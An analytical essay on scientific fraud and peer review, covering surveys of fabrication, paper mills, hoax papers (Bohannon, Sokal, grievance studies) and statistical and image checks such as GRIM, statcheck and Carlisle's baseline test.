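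An honest author makes mistakes unknowingly and does not hide them, so a reviewer who asks for another analysis or measurement has a fair chance of finding one. A forger can make up data to support a conclusion chosen in advance and to satisfy the reviewer. Schön adjusted his data to agree with established theory, so the results looked right to the people best qualified to judge them.

Suppose that of 100 manuscripts, 70 are correct, 25 contain an honest but fatal mistake and five are forged, and that reviewers ask every author for an additional measurement. The new result supports 90% of the correct papers and 30% of the mistaken ones, but it supports all of the forged ones because the forgers make it up.

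| | Before the check | After the check |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 70 | 63 |
| Honestly mistaken | 25 | 7.5 |
| Forged | 5 | 5 |
| Forged, as a share of the remaining papers | 5% | 6.6% |

The request is well worth making, since it removes most of the mistaken papers. But the forged papers all pass, so they make up a larger share of the papers that remain. A second request of the same kind would raise their share to 7.8%. Adding reviewers has the same weakness if they ask the questions the forger expects.

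Forgers get caught through details they did not think to make consistent. Schön produced plausible curves but reused the noise, and Surgisphere's tables conflicted with Australia's death count. The more data forgers publish, the more details they have to keep consistent, and statistical and image tests can detect the inconsistencies. Someone who published less and invented new noise for each figure would be much harder to catch. The known cases are therefore a biased sample, made up of forgers who were careless or whose claims were important enough to be examined closely.

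### How common fabrication is

Surveys are one way to estimate how many cases go undetected. In *How Many Scientists Fabricate and Falsify Research?*, Daniele Fanelli (2009) pooled earlier surveys and found that about 2% of scientists admitted to having fabricated, falsified or modified data at least once. When surveys asked about colleagues, about 14% of respondents knew of someone who had falsified data. The 14% figure doesn't measure how many scientists falsify data, because several respondents may have had the same colleague in mind. The 2% figure is probably too low, since people have good reasons not to confess.

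*Prevalence of questionable research practices, research misconduct and their potential explanatory factors* (Gopalakrishna, ter Riet and colleagues, 2022) reports a Dutch survey answered by 6,813 researchers. To make misconduct safer to admit, the survey used a randomised-response method for those questions. In such methods, chance determines whether some people answer truthfully or give a prescribed answer, so a "yes" doesn't prove that an individual committed misconduct, but statisticians can still estimate the overall rate. An estimated 4.3% had fabricated data in the previous three years, and an estimated 4.2% had falsified them.

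These rates are higher than Fanelli's, although they cover a shorter period. Only about a fifth of the invited researchers took part, and the method is sensitive to careless answers when the true rate is low, so the estimate could be wrong in either direction. Neither survey shows what share of papers contains invented data, because a researcher who fabricated once may have published dozens of honest papers.

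Paper mills produce fabrication on a much larger scale. These businesses sell authorship of manuscripts that are often made up or copied, usually to researchers who need publications for a job or promotion. Richardson, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *The entities enabling scientific fraud at scale are large, resilient, and growing rapidly*, a study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, collected lists of suspected paper-mill articles and compared their growth with that of science as a whole:

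| | Doubling time | Equivalent annual growth |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected paper-mill articles | 1.5 years | 59% |
| Retracted articles | 3.3 years | 23% |
| All scientific articles | 15 years | 5% |

At that rate, the number of suspected paper-mill articles would increase tenfold in five years. The count includes only articles that someone has flagged, so better detection may explain some of the growth. It also excludes articles from mills that leave no recognisable traces.

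Some of this fraud depends on corrupt editors or reviewers. Richardson and colleagues found that 45 editors at the journal *PLOS ONE* handled 1.3% of its articles but about 30% of those it later retracted. The publisher Hindawi retracted more than 8,000 articles in 2023, according to *The Challenges of Scientific Publishing*. One of its notices, *Retracted* (2023), lists meaningless content and manipulated peer review among the possible reasons. Better reviewing would do little to stop fraudsters who help choose their own reviewers.

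### Should reviewers look for fraud?

Many editors think referees should not be expected to screen for fraud. Donald Levy, who edited the *Journal of Chemical Physics*, told Physics Today after the Schön affair that "referees need to assume that the authors are operating in good faith". He argued that it becomes nearly impossible to evaluate a paper once referees admit the possibility of fraud, and that screening every manuscript would damage scientific progress. INGSA's *The Lancet has made one of the biggest retractions in modern history* likewise attributes the Surgisphere retraction to the fact that peer review is not designed to detect anomalous data.

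Gelman's *Surgisphere scandal legacy media Lancet still dont get it* (2020) quotes a *New York Times* report in which the editors of the two medical journals similarly insisted that the review process was still working, although Richard Horton of *The Lancet* called the paper "a monumental fraud".

Levy is right about the harm of treating every author as a suspect. Suppose 1% of manuscripts are fabricated, and suspicious reviewers would catch 80% of these but also wrongly suspect 5% of honest authors. Out of 1,000 manuscripts, they would flag eight fabricated and about 50 honest ones, so about six out of seven suspicions would be false.

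But if reviewers are not responsible for detecting fraud, journals and governments should not treat peer review as evidence that the data are real. The WHO and national regulators acted on the *Lancet* paper within days. Someone else also has to check the data. Bell Labs began requiring its scientists to archive their computer records and post manuscripts internally for comment. *The Lancet* began requiring more than one author to have access to the data and verify them, which addresses the weakness Marshall identified. That rule would not stop authors who collude, and it might not have stopped Schön, whose co-authors had his processed results and trusted him.

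Journals can also concentrate on the papers where fraud would do the most harm. After the South Korean scientist Hwang Woo-suk published fabricated stem-cell research in *Science*, a panel commissioned by the journal recommended that editors formally assess how likely a paper is to be deceptive and what the consequences would be if it were. Editors would then demand the data behind any paper that could halt drug trials around the world, however trustworthy its authors seemed.

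Random audits would let journals check data without accusing anyone. If *Nature* and *Science* had demanded the raw data for a random 5% of the papers they accepted, they would have had about a 54% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁵) of selecting at least one of Schön's 15 papers, and he would have had almost no raw files to send.

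## Hoax papers: Sokal, Bohannon and the grievance studies

Schön wanted his invented results to remain accepted. Hoaxers also submit work they know to be worthless, but they plan to reveal the hoax, so readers eventually learn what was wrong with the paper and how the journal handled it.

A hoax paper's acceptance is hard to interpret. The journal may not have reviewed the paper at all. Its reviewers may have read the paper carefully but believed invented data, which they usually have no way to check. Or they may have approved an argument that was plainly nonsense. Only the last case suggests that reviewers can't judge work in their own field.

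### Bohannon's cancer papers

In 2013 the science journalist John Bohannon sent fake cancer research to 304 open-access journals, which anyone can read for free. The journals he chose charge authors to publish, so they have a financial reason to accept papers. Retraction Watch's *Science reporter spoofs hundreds of open access journals with fake papers* (2013) quotes his description of the method. Every paper claimed that a molecule from a species of lichen slowed the growth of a type of cancer cell. A computer program filled in the molecule, the lichen and the cell, so the papers looked different but had the same scientific content.

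Bohannon meant the flaws to be easy to find. Hawkes reports in *Spoof research paper is accepted by 157 journals* that the paper claimed the effect depended on the dose, but its own data showed no such relationship. A reviewer could see this from the paper alone. If reviewers objected to the science, Bohannon sent back a version with more photos of lichens and more detail on the methods but the same fatal flaws, according to CJR's *Openly accessible* (2013). He withdrew each paper once a journal accepted it.

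By the time *Science* published the results, 157 journals had accepted the paper and 98 had rejected it. Another 20 had not decided, and 29 seemed to be defunct. Inside Higher Ed reports that 60% of the accepted papers showed no sign of peer review, but the figure appears to describe all 255 decisions, since 106 journals (42%) showed some sign of having reviewed the paper. About 70% of those 106 accepted it, which gives roughly these numbers:

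| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some sign of review | 74 | 32 | 106 |
| No sign of review | 83 | 66 | 149 |
| All decisions | 157 | 98 | 255 |

Journals that reviewed the paper were more likely to accept it than those that did not (70% against 56%), but this doesn't mean that review made decisions worse. Competent editors could see that the paper was hopeless and reject it without review, so their journals were not counted among those that reviewed it.

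Reviewers noticed scientific problems in only 36 of the 304 submissions, and editors accepted 16 of those anyway. If all 16 are among the 74 papers accepted after review, reviewers overlooked the flaws in about 58 of the 157 accepted papers. For the other 99 or so, either nobody seems to have reviewed the paper or the editor ignored the objections. Bohannon's result is therefore mainly evidence about journals that do not carry out or act on peer review, and much weaker evidence about what reviewers can detect.

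Better-run journals mostly rejected the paper. *PLOS ONE*, a large open-access journal, rejected it two weeks after sending it out for review, and was the only journal to raise its ethical problems, such as the missing information about how the researchers had treated the animals that supplied the cells. Among journals that reached a decision, three of the 39 in the Web of Science, a selective index of journals, accepted the paper (8%), compared with 154 of the other 216 (71%). These figures come from a comment under The Scholarly Kitchen's *Open Access Sting Reveals Deception, Missed Opportunities* (2013), apparently from someone who worked on the index.

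Journals published by Elsevier, Wolters Kluwer and Sage all accepted Bohannon's hoax paper, so a well-known publisher was not a reliable sign of quality. The Sage journal asked for no changes and sent an invoice for $3,100. Two Hindawi journals rejected the paper, and a Hindawi representative told Bohannon it was a relief to know that the system was working. Ten years later Hindawi had to retract more than 8,000 articles. A journal that rejects one bad paper from a stranger can still be vulnerable to paper mills or corrupt editors.

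### The missing comparison group

Bohannon sent nothing to subscription journals, so his test can't show whether open-access journals are worse. The biologist Michael Eisen called this the most glaring problem with the study. Peter Suber, who directed Harvard's Open Access Project, argued that it exposed dishonest journals rather than a fault in open access.

Bohannon told Retraction Watch that he had considered including subscription journals, but that they often take months or more than a year to decide on a paper. He said he made no claim about which type of journal was better. He told CJR that critics were wrong to call his sample small because he had tested every fee-charging journal, though he actually tested one journal from each of 304 publishers that met his criteria. He also regretted not making it clearer that he was investigating fee-charging journals. A press release for the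 article had promised to expose "the dark side of open-access publishing".

His answer is good enough to support the claim that many fee-charging journals accept papers without checking them, but not a claim about open access in general. Harnad (2013), in *The Science "Sting"*, agreed that the broader claim would need a comparison with subscription journals, perhaps of similar age and influence, but expected that open-access journals would still accept more of the fake papers.

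Bohannon also did not submit a sound version of the paper for comparison. If the journals had accepted 62% of sound papers too, their decisions would have contained no information about quality, whereas a 95% acceptance rate would have shown that even this weak group had some ability to tell good work from bad.

### Computer-generated papers at established publishers

Subscription publishers have let through papers that were even worse. SCIgen is a free program that strings together computer science phrases into papers that look real but mean nothing. Van Noorden (2014), in *Publishers withdraw more than 120 gibberish papers*, reported that Cyril Labbé, a French computer scientist, had found such papers in more than 30 conference proceedings published between 2008 and 2013. Springer had published 16 of them and IEEE, an engineering society, more than 100, in proceedings sold by subscription.

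Labbé searched for vocabulary characteristic of SCIgen. The program draws on a limited stock of phrases, so its papers resemble one another much more than papers by different people do. In 2012 he told IEEE about 85 fakes. After more turned up, Springer released his detection software for free in 2015. Retraction Watch's *Publisher retracting five papers because of clear evidence* (2021) describes five more computer-generated papers at IOP Publishing, which Labbé helped to assess. His method works on programs whose text has recognisable patterns, but it would not catch nonsense written by a person, and language models now write far more varied text than SCIgen does.

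Springer said its proceedings were supposed to have been peer reviewed, while IEEE did not say whether its papers had been, according to Freethought Blogs' *Gibberish papers discovered and withdrawn* (2014). A computer scientist would need only a few minutes to see that a SCIgen paper is meaningless, so probably nobody competent read these papers. But nobody knows how many SCIgen papers other conferences rejected, so the 120 acceptances can't be turned into a failure rate or compared with Bohannon's 62%.

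### Sokal's article in *Social Text*

The best-known academic hoax did not involve peer review. In 1996 Alan Sokal, a physicist at New York University, published "Transgressing the Boundaries: Toward a Hermeneutics of Quantum Gravity" in *Social Text*, a cultural studies journal. In *Throwing a spanner in the text*, Sokal explains that he wanted to know whether the journal would publish nonsense if it sounded good and flattered the editors' preconceptions.

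In a letter printed in Lingua Franca's *Mystery Science Theater* (1996), the philosophers Paul Boghossian and Thomas Nagel give an example of Sokal's nonsense. He had linked "pro-choice" politics to the axiom of choice in mathematics. The axiom is that for any collection of non-empty, non-overlapping sets, there is a set with exactly one member from each. It has nothing to do with abortion, as anyone could learn by looking it up.

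The literary scholar Stanley Fish objected that research depends on trust and that Sokal had abused it. Boghossian and Nagel replied that referees have to trust reports of experiments, which they usually can't verify, but that Sokal had made an argument and reported no experiments. The editors could judge the argument by reading it, whether or not Sokal believed it. This makes his hoax a cleaner test of judgment than one based on invented data.

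Sokal's hoax tested only the editors of *Social Text*. Andrew Ross, one of them, explained that it was a journal of opinion without peer review, and that they had accepted the article after some hesitation as the work of a progressive physicist. He called publishing it a mistake. The literary scholar Franco Moretti, in a letter in *Lingua Franca*, thought the editors had published it simply because they knew little physics and didn't ask anyone who knew more. Someone who knew the subject might have stopped the article, so its publication doesn't show what expert reviewers would have done.

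Even so, the editors chose to publish claims they could not assess. Bruce Robbins, another editor, admitted that ignorance of science and enthusiasm for a supposed political ally had produced "a case of temporary blindness". In his statement, reprinted in The Mumpsimus' *The Sokal Hoax at 15* (2011), he left open whether the failure reflected a wider problem in the field. Sokal later wrote that not much followed from the mere fact of publication, which showed only that the editors of one rather marginal journal had neglected their duty.

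Some readers also didn't realize the article was a hoax. Steven Fuller, a sociologist who had contributed to the same issue, at first thought Sokal was a sincere physicist who knew too little about the history of physics. An expert reader may notice that an article is weak without suspecting that its author is insincere.

### The grievance studies papers

A later, larger hoax did test peer review. Helen Pluckrose, James Lindsay and Peter Boghossian wrote 20 papers in 2017 and 2018. Pluckrose was a magazine editor, Lindsay had a doctorate in mathematics, and Boghossian (not the Paul Boghossian who defended Sokal) was a philosopher at Portland State University. They targeted fields such as gender studies and critical race theory, which they called "grievance studies" because they believed that scholars there put political complaints ahead of truth.

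Lindsay and Boghossian had tried a cruder hoax in 2017, with a paper that blamed penises for climate change. After an unranked journal rejected it, they placed it in one that charged authors to publish. Crooked Timber's *Prickly questions* (2017) pointed out that this showed very little about gender studies. Pluckrose, Lindsay and Boghossian accept much of the criticism in *Academic Grievance Studies and the Corruption of Scholarship* (2018). For the new project they chose mostly ranked journals, refused to pay fees and agreed to confess if an editor or reviewer asked whether a paper was a hoax.

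They first expected leading journals to publish obvious nonsense, and within a few months they concluded that they had been wrong. So they studied the fields' literature, cited real work and used reviewers' comments to make their papers more acceptable. When the project ended, the papers stood as follows:

| Outcome | Papers |
|---|---|
| Accepted, including four already published | 7 |
| Under review, or awaiting revision or another submission | 7 |
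| Abandoned | 6 |

The hoaxers estimated that 10 to 12 papers would eventually have been accepted. They had to stop early because a Twitter account that mocks weak scholarship drew attention to one of the published papers, and journalists could find no trace of its author.

That paper was about dog parks in Portland, Oregon. Its fictional author, "Helen Wilson", claimed to have inspected the genitals of nearly 10,000 dogs while asking the owners about their own sexuality. The paper treated the dogs' behaviour as evidence about "rape culture" and suggested training men in ways similar to dog training. One reviewer called it "incredibly innovative" and praised the fieldwork, and the journal, *Gender, Place and Culture*, chose it as one of 12 lead articles for its anniversary.

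At least two other accepted papers relied on invented data: a study of men at a restaurant with scantily dressed waitresses, and one that linked men's use of sex toys to their attitudes towards transgender people. The reviewers, like Schön's, could not have known that the observations were made up. But they could have questioned whether anyone would inspect 10,000 dogs, and whether the data supported the conclusions. One reviewer did question the rigour of the restaurant study.

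The other four accepted papers depended mainly on their arguments or writing, and they differ in how damaging they are. One was a rambling monologue, partly produced by a program that generates teenage poetry. The *Journal of Poetry Therapy* accepted it without requesting changes, which is hard to defend. Another argued that hoaxes against social justice scholarship are unethical. The hoaxers didn't believe this, but many scholars do, and *Hypatia*, a journal of feminist philosophy, could reasonably publish a competent argument for it.

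A third reworked part of a chapter of Hitler's *Mein Kampf* as a call for feminist solidarity, and the social-work journal *Affilia* accepted it. This may be less damning than it sounds, because the chapter is largely about building a political party, and little of what makes it abhorrent may have remained after the hoaxers replaced its aims and added feminist theory. They also wrote two papers based on passages in which Hitler attacks Jews, replacing Jews with white people in one and with men in the other. Journals rejected both, although reviewers of the one about white people praised its subject and saw potential in it.

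Some reviewers noticed serious problems. One at *Porn Studies* advised the authors to drop their statistics because a sample of four people was too small to analyse. *Hypatia* declined a paper on classroom teaching but invited the authors to resubmit it. Pluckrose and colleagues say that the reviewers who requested revisions raised no objection to the paper's proposal to make privileged students sit on the floor in chains.

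Spruce, Breslow and Ojeda (2018) argue that the hoaxers mistook reviewers' generosity for approval. This is plausible for the papers that journals rejected, since reviewers often encourage authors whose work isn't ready. It is less plausible for the dog park paper, which a reviewer said "must be published".

The number of accepted papers also exaggerates how easily a given journal was fooled, because the hoaxers could revise a rejected paper and send it elsewhere. *Men and Masculinities* rejected the restaurant study before *Sex Roles* accepted it. If each journal had a 20% chance of accepting a bad paper, an author who tried four journals would have a 59% chance of getting it accepted (1 − 0.8⁴).

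The hoaxers' central claim was that reviewers in these fields let political sympathy replace scepticism. The comments give this some support, since several reviewers said they agreed with a paper's politics or conclusions. But a welcome conclusion can make reviewers less critical in other fields too, as the experiment at two orthopaedics journals found. To show that the problem is worse in gender studies, the hoaxers would have needed to send equally flawed papers to other fields, or versions with the opposite politics to the same journals. They acknowledged that their study was not "particularly controlled" and said it did not show that academia as a whole was corrupt. Phipps (2018) argued in *What the ‘grievance studies’ hoax is really about* that the hoax revealed more about the hoaxers' politics than about the fields' shortcomings.

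Portland State University found that Peter Boghossian had broken its rules by doing research on human subjects, the editors and reviewers, without approval from its ethics board. Warning them would have ruined the test, but researchers who deceive participants can still ask an ethics board to weigh the harm beforehand. The *BMJ* and the AI conferences tested reviewers with the cooperation of editors or program chairs.

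The hoaxers predicted that journals might respond by checking authors' identities, which they thought would only protect journals from embarrassment. Identity checks would have stopped "Helen Wilson", but not Sokal, who used his own name, or the three accepted papers submitted under the name of Richard Baldwin, a real academic who let the hoaxers use his name. Asking for the dog park field notes would have been more useful, because it would also have tested a real author who had invented the data.

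## Checking numbers and images by software

Asking authors for field notes or raw data helps only if someone has time to go through them. Other checks need only the manuscript. They use arithmetic or compare images to find contradictory results, and software can run most of them on thousands of papers.

### Means that cannot exist

Nick Brown and James Heathers devised the GRIM test, short for "granularity-related inconsistency of means". It applies to averages of whole numbers, such as answers on a scale from 1 to 7. Suppose a paper reports that 28 people gave a mean answer of 5.19. Their answers must add up to a whole number. A total of 145 gives a mean of 5.18 and a total of 146 gives 5.21, so either the reported mean or the reported number of people is wrong.

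*Assumptions, Borderline Cases, and Misapplications of the GRIM Test in Forensic Metascience* (2026) gives a general method for checking a reported mean. The checker multiplies the lowest and highest values that round to the mean by the number of people, then looks for a whole number between the two results. For a mean of 5.19 from 28 people, the results are 5.185 × 28 = 145.18 and 5.195 × 28 = 145.46, with no whole number between them.

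The test works best on small samples. With 28 people, only 28 of every 100 two-decimal means are possible, so a mean invented without doing the sum has about a 72% chance of failing. Three such means would all pass about 2% of the time. With 100 people or more, every two-decimal mean is possible, so the test can't detect an invented one.

GRIM gives false alarms when the numbers behind the mean are not single whole-number answers. If each of the 28 people answered three questions and the paper averages all 84 answers, a mean of 5.19 is possible, because 436/84 = 5.190. In a dispute over experiments on whether men can smell women's sexual arousal, a critic found several apparently impossible means. The experimenters replied that each score combined two or three ratings, which made some of the means possible. Ages recorded in fractions of a year cause the same problem, as do missing answers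 and dropped zeros. For example, the mean of 16 whole-number answers can round to 3.4 but not to 3.40.

A paper may be unsound even if there is a harmless explanation for a failed test. A trial of relaxation for cancer patients reported means of 5.67 and 5.77 for two groups of 40, and both means fail the test. Totals of 227 and 231 would give 5.675 and 5.775, so the researchers may have cut off the last digit instead of rounding up. But the journal later retracted the article after concerns about its data and p-values.

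According to *Tools of the data detective*, a review of such methods, an impossible mean usually points to carelessness and only rarely to dishonesty. Researchers who combine earlier studies have begun to use GRIM to decide which to trust. *Sinomenine ameliorates rheumatoid arthritis in rodent models*, a 2026 meta-analysis of a plant compound, flagged seven of the 11 studies it could test. Leaving them out hardly changed the overall result.

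### Recalculating p-values

Psychologists usually report a statistical test in a fixed format, such as "t(28) = 2.20, p = .036". The t is the size of an effect divided by its standard error, and 28 is the degrees of freedom, which depends on the sample size. These two numbers determine the p-value, so anyone can recalculate it. In Excel, T.DIST.2T(2.2, 28) gives 0.036.

Statcheck, a free program by Sacha Epskamp and Michèle Nuijten, does this for every result it can read in an article. If the article gave p = .02 for this test, statcheck would mark an inconsistency. It would mark p = .06 as a "gross inconsistency", because the correct value is on the other side of the 0.05 threshold. The program allows for rounding. A result of t(28) = 2.0 with p < .05 looks wrong, since t = 2.0 gives p = 0.055, but the t-value may have been almost 2.05 before rounding, which gives p just below 0.05.

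Nuijten, Hartgerink and colleagues (2015), in *The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)*, ran statcheck on 30,717 articles from eight journals. Statcheck found 258,105 readable results in 16,695 of the articles. Of those 16,695 articles, 49.6% had at least one inconsistent p-value and 12.9% had at least one gross inconsistency.

Half of articles can contain an error even if far fewer than half of all results are wrong. The median article had 11 results, and if errors were independent, an error rate of 6% per result would put at least one error in about half of such articles. Most errors leave the conclusion unchanged. Gross errors are more worrying because they were more common among results that authors reported as significant. Some authors may have reported p-values slightly lower than they were, or they may have checked disappointing results more carefully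 than welcome ones.

Statcheck's critics are mainly concerned about false alarms. Researchers who run many tests often raise their p-values to allow for this, and statcheck flags the corrected values as errors. Nuijten and colleagues argued that this hardly matters because only 96 of their 30,717 articles contained the word "Bonferroni", the best-known correction. That is weak evidence, since there are other corrections. Their own comparison with a hand check of 49 articles suggests a larger problem. Statcheck marked 56 results as inconsistent, of which 11 were corrected p-values. Another 11 had p = .000, which is impossible but usually means that the statistical software rounded to three decimals.

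In the same comparison, statcheck read only 67.5% of the results that people had found by hand, because it skips most tables and any results that aren't in the standard format. It did about as well as the hand check on gross inconsistencies, finding eight compared with ten.

Later validation studies, summarised in *The replication crisis has led to positive structural, procedural, and community changes*, found that statcheck detects more than 83% of errors and does not flag more than 96% of correct results. If 50 of 1,000 results were wrong, then at those minimum rates statcheck would flag about 42 of the 50 errors and 38 of the 950 correct results, so nearly half of its flags would be false. This is tolerable when a journal checks manuscripts before publication, because an author can resolve most flags in a minute, but less so when someone publishes the flags as evidence against the author.

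By 2019 several psychology journals were using statcheck to screen submissions, according to Scientific American's *How a Data Detective Exposed Suspicious Medical Trials*. The program is of little use in medicine, where journals rarely follow the format it needs.

### Groups that are too similar or too different

John Carlisle, an anaesthetist in Torquay, England, and an editor of the journal *Anaesthesia*, applied another test to medical trials. When researchers assign patients to groups at random, the groups differ slightly in age, weight and other characteristics. Trial reports list these in a baseline table. Groups that differ too much suggest faulty randomisation or a misprint, and groups that differ too little suggest someone may have made up the numbers to look balanced.

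Suppose two groups of 50 patients have mean ages of 54.0 and 54.1, with a standard deviation of 10 years. The standard error of the difference is 10 × √(2/50), or 2 years, so chance would produce a difference of 0.1 years or less only about 4% of the time. One match this close means little, but the table might list five unrelated measurements that all match as closely. Carlisle's method converts each probability into a z-score (the number of standard deviations from the average), which is −1.75 for a probability of 4%. It then adds the five scores and divides by √5 to get −3.9, which corresponds to a probability of about 1 in 22,000.

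The method gives each trial a combined p-value, which is close to 0 if the groups are very similar and close to 1 if they are very different. If nothing is wrong and the method's assumptions hold, 10% of trials should have a value below 0.05 or above 0.95. *Data fabrication and other reasons for non-random sampling* (Carlisle, 2017) tested 5,087 trials from eight journals. Of the unretracted trials, 15.2% were in these ranges, compared with 43% of the 72 retracted ones.

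An extreme value is still a poor guide to whether a particular trial is false. Journals had retracted only 31 of the 794 trials in the extreme ranges. With a much stricter threshold of 1 in 10,000, the test flagged 90 trials, including eight of the 72 retracted ones. Seven of those eight were by Yoshitaka Fujii, a Japanese anaesthetist whom an earlier analysis by Carlisle had helped to expose.

Some of the other flagged trials did have serious problems. *Scientific American* reported that by 2019 journals had retracted at least ten of the 90 and corrected six. The best known was a trial of the Mediterranean diet in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Its authors had made a mistake in assigning participants to groups, though nobody suggested fraud. They removed the faulty data and republished the study with similar conclusions.

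### The dispute over the baseline test

Senn (2017), in *Fishing for fakes with Fisher*, raised three objections to the 2017 analysis. One was that the method assumes baseline measurements are unrelated, but tall people tend to be heavier and older people tend to have weaker lungs. If the five measurements in the example always rose and fell together, they would count as a single close match, with a probability of 4% instead of 1 in 22,000.

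Many trials also don't use simple randomisation, on which the method is based. They assign patients in small blocks, or in ways that deliberately balance the groups, so the groups are more alike than they would otherwise be. And a chance imbalance can make a journal more likely to publish a trial, because journals prefer positive results. If the treatment group happens to start out healthier, a useless drug may seem to work.

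Carlisle replied in a comment that he had listed correlation and blocking as possible causes and could not adjust for them without data on individual patients. He agreed that when the data don't fit the model, one should suspect the model first. By then, an editorial accompanying his paper had referred to "miscreants", and the editor of another journal, *Anesthesiology*, had called the paper "ethically questionable" for naming trials that might be sound.

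A newer study shows how much depends on correlation. Klang and Olsson (2026), in *Distribution of combined p-values for baseline variables in a consecutive sample*, applied the method to 568 trials in all areas of medicine that the PubMed database had indexed during 18 days in 2022. They repeated the calculation for several assumed correlations between the measurements in each trial:

| Assumed correlation | Groups too similar | Groups too different | Either |
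|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.9% | 18.3% | 26.2% |
| 0.4 | 3.3% | 13.7% | 17.1% |
| 0.8 | 1.1% | 8.1% | 9.2% |
| Expected by chance | 5% | 5% | 10% |

If the correlation between measurements is 0.4, the excess of trials with groups that are too similar, which one would expect from crude fabrication, disappears. The excess of trials with groups that are too different remains even at a correlation of 0.8, which is implausibly high for all pairs of measurements to have. Mix-ups between standard deviations and standard errors could explain about a fifth of the extreme results. In a group of 50 patients, the standard error of a mean is about a seventh of the standard deviation, so printing it in place of the standard deviation makes an ordinary difference look enormous. Blocking seems to matter less than Senn feared, since trials that balanced their groups on chosen characteristics were no more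 likely to look too similar.

Klang and Olsson recommend the method for choosing which trials to examine more closely, and the evidence supports that use, but not clearing a trial because it passes. Researchers who tested trials from spine journals told readers they could generally assume the trials were genuine. *Accuracy and distribution of baseline categorical variables and p-values* objected that only an investigation, not a published table, can show whether fraud is present or absent.

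### What patients' individual data revealed

Carlisle also found false data more often when he had more than a summary table. In *False individual patient data and zombie randomised controlled trials submitted to Anaesthesia*, Carlisle (2020) examined 526 trials that the journal received between February 2017 and March 2020. He had a spreadsheet of each patient's measurements for 153 trials, and found false data in 67 of them (44%). He found false data in only six of the 373 trials without spreadsheets (2%). He called 40 trials with spreadsheets and three without "zombies", meaning that their problems were bad enough to justify retraction.

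"False" data included copied tables, repeated blocks of values, impossible values and incorrect calculations, not only invented data. Anyone can run his simplest checks on a spreadsheet by colouring duplicated values, sorting the rows by age, height and weight, looking for repeated sequences, counting how often each final digit occurs, and recalculating the means in the manuscript. In one trial with 536 patients, he could see copied segments only after sorting the rows. *Anaesthesia* had already published that trial after five rounds of revision, because it did not request the spreadsheet until the month the paper appeared.

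Occasionally the manuscript alone was enough to raise suspicion. One trial reported 32 results as numbers of patients, such as 26 out of 100, and every number of patients was even. If odd and even numbers were equally likely, the probability of this would be about 1 in 4 billion.

The 44% comes from trials whose data the journal chose to request, so it can't be taken as the rate of false data in medical trials generally. Until early 2019, the journal requested spreadsheets only when something about a trial looked suspicious. It then began requesting them for every trial from seven countries that submitted many: China, Egypt, India, Iran, Japan, South Korea and Turkey. Ioannidis (2020), in *Hundreds of thousands of zombie randomised trials circulate among us*, called the 153 trials "a biased, select sample". He still used the rates in these seven countries to estimate that they alone had produced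 200,000 to 300,000 false trials. That estimate assumes that their submissions to one anaesthesia journal represent all of their medical research.

The change of policy allows a fairer comparison. Carlisle's table of trials by country gives these totals for all submissions, whether or not the journal had a spreadsheet:

| | Trials submitted | With spreadsheets | With false data |
|---|---|---|---|
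| Seven countries, before March 2019 | 184 | 13 | 12 (7%) |
| Seven countries, from March 2019 | 126 | 108 | 50 (40%) |
| Other countries, before March 2019 | 130 | 3 | 1 (1%) |
| Other countries, from March 2019 | 86 | 29 | 12 (14%) |

(The table's counts add up to 75 trials with false data, two more than the paper's text gives.)

In the seven countries, the share of trials found to contain false data rose sixfold once the journal routinely asked for spreadsheets. Most of the false data had probably been there all along, but editors could not see it without the spreadsheets. The comparison includes every submission from those countries, so suspicion about individual trials can't explain the rise, and researchers there are unlikely to have suddenly become six times less reliable.

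Part of the rise may come from how Carlisle judged the trials. He worked alone, knew where each trial came from and admits that he was quicker to call a trial a zombie if its authors had submitted one before. This matters most when comparing countries. Among trials with spreadsheets from March 2019, he found false data at similar rates in the seven countries (48 of 108) and elsewhere (12 of 29), but he called 34 of the first group zombies and only one of the second. The difference could be real, or he could have accepted innocent explanations more readily from some authors than from others.

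In *Risk of bias and problematic trials*, Bramley, Hulman and Wanstall (2024) checked the manuscripts of 209 of the later submissions for warning signs. All 35 trials that the journal had judged bad enough for retraction had come with spreadsheets. They were all single-centre and tended to have fewer authors, but nothing else reliably set their manuscripts apart. On a standard checklist for bias in trials, 34% of them received the worst rating, compared with 44% of trials with milder problems. The baseline test did no better, as Carlisle found that 84% of the trials with false data had unremarkable baseline tables.

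This is the strongest evidence so far that reviewers miss false data because they don't see the data. Checking the data is also practical. Carlisle told Ioannidis that he spent about three hours on each trial with a spreadsheet, no longer than many reviewers spend on a manuscript, though less experienced people would probably need more time.

Most authors will share their data if a journal asks before deciding on the paper. *Ask, and it shall be given you* (Bramley, 2024) describes nine months in which *Anaesthesia* requested data for every trial it sent out for review, regardless of country. Of 68 sets of authors, 59 (87%) provided them. Six (9%) responded by reporting errors in their own manuscripts, before anyone had looked at the data. Bramley did not measure how many of the datasets were false, so the rate of false data in an unselected group of trials remains unknown.

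Researchers who summarise published trials often can't get patients' data, so they rely on broader screening. *Publishers' Response to Post‐Publication Concerns About Clinical Research in Women's Health* describes a project that applied a trustworthiness checklist to 374 trials in 18 reviews of pregnancy and childbirth research. Its researchers concluded that 95 trials (25%) should be left out. Leaving them out changed the conclusions or implications of six reviews in important ways.

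### Duplicated images

Much of the evidence in biology consists of pictures. One common type is the Western blot, in which dark bands show how much of a protein each sample contains. If a researcher uses the same picture for two different experiments, it does not support at least one of the reported results.

Bik, Casadevall and Fang (2016), in *The Prevalence of Inappropriate Image Duplication in Biomedical Research Publications*, searched for such duplicates by eye in 20,621 papers from 40 journals. They found them in 782 papers (3.8%), which they sorted by the most serious problem in each:

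| Type of duplication | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The same image used twice | 230 | 29% |
| An image shifted, rotated or flipped | 356 | 46% |
| Parts of an image copied or altered | 196 | 25% |

An author can easily insert the same file twice by accident. Rotating a picture or copying one band within it takes more effort, so Bik and colleagues considered misconduct more likely in those cases, although they could not establish intent. Duplication also tended to recur. When they found duplicates in a paper, they checked other papers by its first and last authors, and 11% of those had duplicates too.

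The true rate is probably above 3.8%, because the search covered only duplicates within a single paper and relied on people to notice them. Later studies of narrower groups of papers report higher rates. *High prevalence of articles with image-related problems in animal studies* found problems in 40% of animal studies of one type of stroke, and it lists other studies with rates ranging from 6% at one journal to more than 25% at another. The studies' methods and samples differ too much for these figures to show a trend.

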